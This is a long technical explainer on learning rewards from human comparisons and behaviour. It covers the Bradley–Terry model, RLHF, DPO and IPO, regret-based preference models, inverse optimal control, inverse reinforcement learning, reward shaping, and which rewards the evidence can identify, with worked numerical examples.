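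$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If segment $A$ has a return of 3 and the other segment has a return of 1, the difference is 2 and judges should prefer $A$ about 88% of the time. Conversely, if judges prefer $A$ in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so the difference in return is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

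Fitting $\hat r$ means minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{winner}\succ\text{loser})$ over all comparisons. If two segments have returns of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13 when the judge prefers the first and 2.13 when the judge prefers the second. Suppose $A$ wins 75 out of 100 comparisons with $B$, and let $d$ be $A$'s return minus $B$'s. The derivative of the total loss with respect to $d$ is $100\,\sigma(d)-75$, which is zero when the predicted probability that $A$ wins is 75%.

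A comparison doesn't show which steps led to the preference, so the model has to infer this from many segments that share some steps and differ in others.

Judges sometimes say they can't compare two segments, and researchers usually discard those answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat them as evidence that objectives conflict. Suppose one car journey is better than another by 3 units on speed and worse by 3 on safety. If speed and safety are added with equal weight, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between the journeys. Their extended model adds the answers "equally good" and "can't compare", and with one choice of parameters it gives "can't compare" a probability of 94%. However, no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, so training may settle on a fit that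 isn't the best.

### The scale comes from the mistakes

The general model divides the difference in return by a temperature $T$, which measures how noisy the judge is. A 75% win rate then implies a difference of $1.10\,T$. Researchers usually set $T=1$, because a careful judge comparing segments with a small difference in return can produce the same win rate as a careless judge comparing segments with a large one. If the designer switches to more careful judges, who prefer $A$ in 90% of comparisons, the fitted difference doubles to $\ln 9\approx2.20$, even though the two segments haven't changed.

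If the judge never makes a mistake, so that $A$ wins every time, no finite value of the fitted difference $d$ minimizes the loss. The loss per comparison is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows, from 0.31 at $d=1$ to 0.007 at $d=5$ and 0.00005 at $d=10$.

Such a judge reveals only an order, which may not be enough to choose between risky actions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of winning $w$ and losing 10. The safe alternative is worth 0, so the gamble is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 10. A judge who compares results without error ranks winning first, the safe result second and losing last, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. A judge who makes mistakes at the Bradley–Terry rate does reveal the difference, but only over many comparisons. That judge prefers the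 safe result to winning about 12 times in 100,000 if $w=9$ and about 2 times if $w=11$.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model to allow for slips of attention, which happen even when one segment is obviously better. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which gives

$$P(A\succ B)=0.05+0.9\,\sigma(d).$$

A 75% win rate now implies a difference of 1.25 instead of 1.10. The change also limits the influence of a single mistake. If the fitted difference is 10 and the judge picks the wrong segment, the loss is about 3 instead of 10. But the change doesn't help with a judge who never errs, because the loss still falls as $d$ grows.

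Designers often set the scale of the reward themselves. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) used a program as an error-free judge. They forced every fitted reward to lie between −1 and 1 because many reward functions fit the judge's answers equally well.

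### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues were the first to show that comparisons could train deep neural networks on complex tasks with a practical amount of human effort. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and learned from the current reward model, a person compared pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

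| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often below the level reached with the true reward |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
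| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time |

Nobody had written a reward function for the last three behaviours, and the researchers did the judging themselves. Teaching the backflips took less than an hour of human time. For Atari, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, and computing about \$25.

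Human feedback sometimes worked better than the true reward. In Enduro, a learner rarely passes another car by chance, so it seldom earns the points for passing. The judges preferred any progress towards passing, so the learner got useful feedback much earlier. But in Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, one learner learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. The researchers also removed early endings from the tasks. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, the learner can infer that falling matters, and they wanted all such information to come from the judge.

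### From robots to language models

Researchers then applied the method to language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the usual procedure to work by Ziegler and colleagues, who applied it to tasks such as summarising text. Later groups used it to train models to follow instructions. The procedure has three stages:

1. The language model learns to imitate good answers.
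2. It writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. A reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, learns from these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first stage.

The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow used this approach, usually known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Drago and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model was still the most common choice in 2026.

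### What are people comparing?

So far the judge has compared the total reward collected during each segment, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. The regret of a single action is

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum over its actions.

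The corridor robot shows how different the two can be. Its reward for a move from cell $x$ is $-(x+1)$, and the best totals from cells 0 to 5 are −15, −14, −12, −9, −5 and 0. Here are three segments of two moves each:

| Segment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal: cells 1, 2, 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal: cells 2, 1, 0 | −5 | 8 |
| Bumping into the wall: cells 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 2 |

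A judge who compares clips by partial return is indifferent between walking towards the goal and walking away from it, and 95% of the time prefers bumping into the wall to walking towards the goal. A judge who compares them by regret prefers walking towards the goal, 88% of the time over bumping into the wall and almost always over walking away. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall. If the clip stops just before the crash, the car hasn't yet lost any reward, so its partial return is higher than that of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the clip with the scrape.

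The difference disappears if the dynamics are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Walks A and B from the beginning of this report have returns of −18 and −24, and regrets of 3 and 9. Both gaps are 6, so both kinds of judge prefer walk A with the same probability.

Partial return and regret also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it has positive regret because it was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either measure, and that training or how the questions are designed can influence which one they use.

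In comparisons collected from online workers in a simulated delivery task, the regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the partial return model did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies better aligned with people. However, the regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they lack expertise. It is also harder to fit, because the best achievable values change whenever the learned reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler and much existing research builds on it.

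### Learning an advantage and calling it a reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the function it learns is not a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it approximates the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is the negative of an action's regret. In the corridor, the two functions are:

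| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for moving left or right | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Advantage of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of moving left | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 | −9 |

The true reward is the same for both directions, so the robot has to plan ahead to find out which is better. The advantage already shows which is better. If the robot treats the advantage as a reward, its best possible total from any cell is 0, which it gets by choosing an action with an advantage of 0 at every step. The optimal policies are therefore the same as before, and they no longer depend on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$, staying in cell 0 was optimal under the original reward, but walking to the goal is optimal when the advantage is the reward.

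This may explain why algorithms that assume partial return work so well even though people don't seem to judge that way. But a learned advantage contains errors, and its largest value in each state may not be exactly 0. Suppose every entry in the corridor is too high by 1.5. Comparisons between segments of equal length are unaffected by such an error, but bumping into the wall now earns 0.5 each time, and the robot can collect that forever. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on whether the robot can collect a positive total by going around a loop. The problem disappears if the robot takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, since adding 1.5 to both actions doesn't change which is higher. The robot then also needs no reinforcement learning after the fitting.

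Knox and colleagues argue that the usual procedure for language models already does something similar. It treats each answer as a complete task, even in a conversation where later turns depend on that answer. If the learned function is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the function is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the answer with the highest advantage is correct.

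### From comparisons straight to a policy

Rafailov and colleagues found another way to avoid the reinforcement learning stage, which they call direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from the same objective as the third stage above. For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. The objective is to maximise

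$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The sum of the logarithms, weighted by $\pi(y)$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

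where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the sum in the second is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The objective is therefore largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

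This formula is of little use for computing the policy, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$,

$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

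The terms in $Z$ have cancelled, and the right-hand side contains no reward. Using it in the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two possible answers half the time, and judges prefer the first in 75% of comparisons. The two-stage method fits a reward difference of $\ln3$, and with $\beta=1$ the best policy gives the first answer 75% of the time. DPO reaches the same 75% in one stage. Both methods reach 90% with $\beta=0.5$ and 63% with $\beta=2$.

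Each DPO update makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. The update is scaled by the probability, implied by the current policy, that the judge prefers the losing answer. The weight is 0.12 if the policy implies an 88% chance that the judge prefers the winner, and 0.88 if it implies a 12% chance. The DPO paper reports that a language model can degenerate without these weights.

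The DPO paper also proves that dropping the explicit reward model loses nothing in principle, as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same comparisons and have the same best policy. DPO selects one reward from each group of rewards that differ in this way.

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, the method did at least as well as PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the third stage. When the models summarised forum posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results don't show which method is better for much larger models.

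### When every judge agrees

Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO can make the penalty ineffective. If the first of two answers wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry difference has no limit, as with the judge who never errs. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy gives the losing answer ever less probability, however large $\beta$ is. This can easily happen by chance. An answer that judges prefer 75% of the time has a 42% chance of winning three comparisons out of three. If a dataset has only one comparison for each pair of answers, every pair looks unanimous.

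A separate reward model gives some protection. Suppose that regularisation or early stopping keeps the difference between its fitted rewards for the two answers at 3. The second stage then gives the winning answer 95% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 65% with $\beta=5$, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the reward model removes an important source of regularisation. DPO training also has to stop at some point, but how far the policy moves then depends on when it stops as well as on $\beta$.

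Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed policy. This probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty, whose strength is now written $\tau$. The loss for one comparison is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

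Each comparison pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$ in the winner's favour. If the first answer wins a fraction $p$ of the time, the targets average out to $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$. With two answers and an even reference policy, the best policies give the first answer with these probabilities:

| Share of comparisons won | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=5$ | IPO, $\tau=1$ | IPO, $\tau=0.2$ |
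|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% | 62% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 92% |

In the last row, $\beta$ has no effect on DPO's answer, but $\tau$ still controls IPO's. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small synthetic experiment, where DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it can accept circular preferences.

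*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target may be too small to reverse the order of two answers if the reference policy strongly favours the worse one. With $\tau=0.1$, the target multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^5\approx148$. If the reference policy favours the worse answer by 1,000 to 1, a trained policy that fits the data perfectly still favours it by about 7 to 1.

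### When one stage and two stages give different results

In the examples with two answers, DPO and the two-stage method had the same optimum unless the judges were unanimous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's over-optimisation to its implicit reward, which has no upper limit and can therefore dominate the penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the ordinary RLHF objective with a different reward. On this view, the limit on IPO's reward protects it from over-optimisation, and a two-stage method with the same reward would have the same optimum.

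The methods can also differ on answers that nobody has compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and $\beta=1$. Judges have compared only the first two, and preferred the first in 75% of comparisons. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so these policies fit equally well:

- 60% for the first answer, 20% for the second and 20% for the third;
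- 30% for the first answer, 10% for the second and 60% for the third.

The outcome depends on where training starts and how the neural network generalises. In the two-stage method, the reward model has to assign the third answer a reward, which determines the policy. If the rewards are $\ln 3$, 0 and 0, the method produces the first policy in the list. If the model mistakenly gives the third answer a reward of 3, the policy produces that answer 83% of the time.

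A reward model that generalises well is an advantage because it can score new answers, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. PPO used such prompts in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, though DPO did better there without them. If the reward model generalises badly, reinforcement learning will train the policy to give answers that the reward model overrates. DPO avoids that risk, but it also has no information about the third answer. Both methods would benefit from new comparisons that include that answer, just as the Pong player needed judges to keep watching as its behaviour changed.

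## How much of an objective can behaviour or comparisons reveal?

DPO does not require choosing among the many rewards that predict the same comparisons, but someone who wants the reward itself, perhaps to understand a person's aims or to train a different machine, has to choose one. Collecting more data may not help, because some objectives fit any amount of it equally well. The kind of evidence determines which objectives cannot be told apart, and this ambiguity matters for some uses of the objective but not others.

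### Which costs explain a given controller?

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed this question for control. Given a control law, find all the costs for which it is optimal. In the one-dimensional regulator, $x'=1.2x+u$, we can answer it by solving the Riccati equation backwards. With the cost $qx^2+u^2$ and the rule $u=-kx$, the formula for the optimal control gives $p=k/(1.2-k)$, and the Riccati equation then gives

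$$q = p-1.2k = \frac{k\,(1.2k-0.44)}{1.2-k}.$$

The rule $u=-0.5x$ is optimal for $q\approx0.11$. The rule $u=-0.3x$ also stabilises the system, shrinking the deviation by 10% per step, but it would be optimal only for $q\approx-0.03$, which rewards deviation from the target. So some workable controllers are not optimal for any sensible cost of this form.

Kalman solved the problem for linear systems in continuous time with a single control input and a quadratic cost. His condition uses the return difference. Imagine disconnecting the motor from the controller, driving it with a force that oscillates at frequency $\omega$, and recording the force the controller asks for in response. The return difference is the injected force minus the requested one, as a multiple of the injected force. For the system $\dot x=Ax+bu$ and the rule $u=-k^\top x$, a stable rule is optimal if and only if

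$$\left|\,1+k^\top(i\omega I-A)^{-1}b\,\right|\ge 1 \quad\text{for every frequency } \omega.$$

Take a cart of unit mass on a frictionless track, at distance $y$ from its mark. The controller applies the force $u=-k_1y-k_2\dot y$. Working out the return difference reduces the condition to $k_1^2+(k_2^2-2k_1)\,\omega^2\ge0$ for every $\omega$, which means $k_2^2\ge2k_1$. With $k_1=1$:

| $k_2$ | Overshoot past the mark | Cost for which this is the best stable rule |
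|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | $y^2-\dot y^2+u^2$ |
| 1.41 | 4% | $y^2+u^2$ |
| 2 | None | $y^2+2\dot y^2+u^2$ |

The first controller fails Kalman's test, and its cost has to reward the cart for moving fast. A more elaborate penalty on the state wouldn't change this. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, considered polynomial penalties and found that if a linear rule controls a controllable linear system, any non-negative cost for which the rule is optimal must be quadratic.

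Costs besides those in the table also lead to the same feedback rule. Multiplying a cost by a positive number leaves the rule unchanged, and so does adding any multiple of $y\dot y$. That product is the rate of change of $y^2/2$, so if the cart ends up at its mark, the extra term's total depends only on where the cart started. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gives general conditions under which two costs lead to the same feedback rule when the dynamics are held fixed.

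### When every controller is optimal

Kalman's costs penalise the state and the control separately. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) also allows cross terms, which multiply the state by the control, and shows that every linear rule based on the present state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost can also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to controllers with internal dynamics.

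It is easy to see why cross terms make such a difference. For the rule $u=-kx$, take the cost

$$(u+kx)^2 = k^2x^2+2kxu+u^2.$$

The squared difference between the controller's action and the action a rule prescribes is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the controller follows the rule. Any rule, even a terrible one, is therefore optimal for the cost defined by this difference. In the regulator, $u=+0.5x$ makes the deviation grow by 70% per step, yet it is optimal for the cost $(u-0.5x)^2$.

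The claim that a controller is optimal therefore means little unless we specify which costs are allowed. Under Kalman's restrictions, an optimal controller never amplifies the effect of small variations in the components at any frequency, because feedback divides that effect by the return difference, whose magnitude is at least one. Kalman saw this as the link between optimal control and the older view of feedback as a way to make a machine less sensitive to variations in its parts. If cross terms are allowed, every linear rule is optimal for some cost, so optimality guarantees nothing, not even stability.

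### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the corresponding problem for rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P$ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions and $P_a$ the table under some other action $a$. The expert's values are $V=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. The reward for being in the present state is the same whatever the expert does next, so the expert's action is best if it leads to states with at least as high an average value:

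$$(P-P_a)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{in every state and for every action } a.$$

The reward $R=0$ satisfies this for every policy, because if nothing matters, all behaviour is optimal. Any constant reward does too.

One way to exclude the zero reward is to assume that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. But a reward of 1 for actions the expert takes and 0 for all others also satisfies this assumption. Such a reward can explain any policy because, like the cost $(u+kx)^2$, it only restates the behaviour.

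This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to copy the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed, lane changes and collisions. If a learner's expected totals for each feature match the expert's, its return is the same as the expert's whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm's policy performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. However, the algorithm may never recover the true weights, so it isn't guaranteed to reveal what the driver cares about.

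### Hints that cancel out

Designers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning. Suppose the corridor robot gets a bonus of 4 for every move to the right. Going from cell 0 to cell 1 and back costs $1+2=3$ and earns 4, so the robot gains 1 on every round trip and can keep repeating it without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting 4 for every move to the left removes this gain. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the basic intuition that, without discounting, a hint is safe if it adds up to zero around every loop.

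Potential-based shaping ensures this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

For the hint in the corridor, $\Phi$ is −4 times the distance to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms along the first $n$ steps of a trajectory:

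$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel. If the task never ends, $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, then $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. If the task ends in a terminal state, the designer has to set $\Phi$ to 0 there, and the last term disappears too. In both cases, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from the return of every trajectory that starts at $s_0$, so it preserves the ranking of all policies from that state, not only which one is best. In the corridor, the direct walk's return changes from −15 to $-15+20=5$.

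Two objectives from earlier are shaped versions of more familiar ones. Shaping the corridor's reward with $\Phi=V^*$ turns it into the optimal advantage, the function that Knox and colleagues found may be learned from people's comparisons. In the regulator, adding $J^*(x')-J^*(x)$ to the cost $x^2+u^2$ gives $2.95\,(u+0.79x)^2$, a multiple of the earlier cost that only restates the controller.

Adding the same constant to every reward in a discounted task that never ends is also a form of shaping, because setting the potential $\Phi$ to $k$ in every state adds $(\gamma-1)k$ to each reward. This fails if the task has a terminal state, because $\Phi$ has to be 0 there.

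Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, that is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Any other change makes a worse policy look optimal under some transition probabilities. When the transition probabilities are fixed and known, more changes become undetectable.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

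Suppose an action leads to a red door or a blue door with equal probability. A reward of 1 at either door has the same average as a reward of 1,001 at the red door and −999 at the blue one, so an agent that maximises expected return will behave identically in both cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a change $S'$-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. For each of several kinds of evidence, they work out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected, even with unlimited evidence of that kind.

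Mistakes make behaviour more informative. An expert who always walks right in the corridor reveals only that right is better. An expert who instead follows a Boltzmann policy, with the optimal advantage as the exponent, goes left 27% of the time in cell 0, 4.7% of the time in cell 1, and about once in 8,000 visits to cell 4. The log-odds of these mistakes are −1, −3 and −9, which are the advantages of going left. An observer can therefore recover the whole advantage table, but can't tell whether the reward was that table or the original $-(x+1)$, since one is a shaped version of the other.

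| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it can't detect | Enough to find the best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions best | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann behaviour | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach | Yes | Yes |
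| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments of any length | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and their zero | Not always | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus positive scaling | Yes | Yes |

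The last two columns assume that the environment stays the same. The noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a known noise level.

Comparing segments reveals more about the objective than comparing whole trajectories because segments can end anywhere. Shaping changes a segment's return by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the segment ends, so comparing segments with different endings will expose the shaping. Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones because they give only an order.

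Whether a learner needs the full ranking of policies depends on whether it can find the best one. Suppose one reward values three policies at 10, 9 and 0, and a second values them at 10, 0 and 9. Both rewards have the same best policy, so optimal behaviour can't distinguish them. A learner that fails to find that policy will settle for the second policy if trained on the first reward, but for the third if trained on the second reward, even though the first reward ranks the third policy last. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it is prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

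These results also assume that the model of human behaviour is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when it isn't. Assuming that the person follows a Boltzmann policy is safe for finding the best policy, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. When the whole ranking of policies matters, the only harmless error in this assumption is a wrong noise level. Assuming that the person is perfectly optimal is not robust to any error.

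### The constant that equal clips hide

Consider a robot that tidies a room with three toys on the floor. At each step it can pick up a toy, stand idle or switch itself off, which ends the episode. Judges compare ten-step clips in which the robot stays on throughout. Suppose their choices fit a reward of 1 for each toy and 0 for each idle step. They then fit a reward of $1+d$ for each toy and $d$ for each idle step equally well, whatever $d$ is. A clip in which the robot picks up three toys has a return of $3+10d$, and one in which it picks up a single toy has a return of $1+10d$. The difference is always 2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges prefer the first clip 88% of the time.

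Once the robot can end the episode, these rewards lead to completely different behaviour. Switching off is worth 0.

| Constant $d$ | Reward for a toy | Reward for an idle step | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Tidies up, then idles forever |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Tidies up, then switches off |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | Switches off immediately |

More comparisons of the same kind won't determine the constant $d$. In practice, an arbitrary convention often sets it, such as Christiano and colleagues' rescaling of rewards to a mean of zero. If the robot in the recorded clips picks up a toy on one step in five, that convention gives $d=-0.2$, and the robot will tidy up and then switch off. If it picks up a toy on every step, the convention gives $d=-1$, and tidying is worth no more than switching off at once. The constant would then depend on how well the robot behaved in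 the clips, not on what the judges want.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, point out the same ambiguity, since adding any constant to the hidden reward leaves the preferences unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless in their problem because every episode has the same number of steps.

Asking judges different questions can reveal the constant $d$. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between segments identify the reward by comparing a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If the noise level is 1, the reward for that step is the log-odds that the judge prefers it to the empty segment. For the tidying robot, judges could compare ten idle steps with ten steps in which the robot is switched off. If they have no preference, $d=0$. If they choose the switched-off robot in 73% of comparisons, ten idle steps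 are worth −1, so $d=-0.1$. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what remains hidden when every segment must have a certain length.

### Rewards that agree here and disagree elsewhere

A robot may learn its reward in a simulator and then use it in a real building where the floor is more slippery. Return to the two doors. One reward pays 1 at either door, and the other pays 1,001 at red and −999 at blue. Suppose the agent can also do nothing, for a reward of 0. With even odds, both rewards favour the doors by 1. If the probability of the blue door rises from 50% to 50.1%, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages

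$$0.499\times1001-0.501\times999=-1.$$

The agent with the second reward now does nothing. Larger payments would make it sensitive to an even smaller change.

This is why, as Skalse and Abate prove, a method that can't detect redistribution can learn a reward as far from the true one as their distance measure allows, however slightly the dynamics change. Any method that learns only from optimal or Boltzmann behaviour has this problem. Comparisons of segments reveal more, because a judge who sees a clip ending at the blue door will object to it. But they reveal nothing about transitions that were impossible during training and become possible later.

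The result is about what the evidence guarantees, but a learner is unlikely to infer payments of 1,001 and −999. If the true reward is probably simple, and the algorithm looks for a simple reward, the inferred reward may agree with the true one in the new environment as well. Skalse and Abate describe this as a way to make their analysis less pessimistic, but the guarantee then comes from an assumption about the reward rather than from the data.

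Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state prevents redistribution, but the remaining rewards can still fail when the dynamics change. In the corridor, the advantage table gives 0 for pressing "right" in any cell and a negative number for pressing "left". If the controls are reversed, so that "right" moves the robot left, the original reward would still lead the robot to the goal by pressing "left". Under the advantage table, pressing "right" still gives 0, so the robot bumps into the wall forever, because the table has the old dynamics built into it. If the table instead assigned its numbers to movements between cells, with 0 for any move towards the goal, the robot would still get there. The cancelling argument for shaping doesn't depend on transition probabilities, so a shaped reward keeps the same optimal behaviour as the original reward under new dynamics, as long as its potentials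 follow the states the robot actually visits.

Two costs that lead to the same rule on one machine can also lead to different rules on another. In the regulator, $x^2+u^2$ and $(u+0.79x)^2$ both lead to the rule $u=-0.79x$. Suppose they are used on a machine whose deviation doubles at each step without control, $x'=2x+u$. Under the first cost, the best rule becomes $u=-1.62x$, and the deviation shrinks to 38% of its previous size at each step. Under the second, the best rule is still $u=-0.79x$, and the deviation grows by 21% per step.

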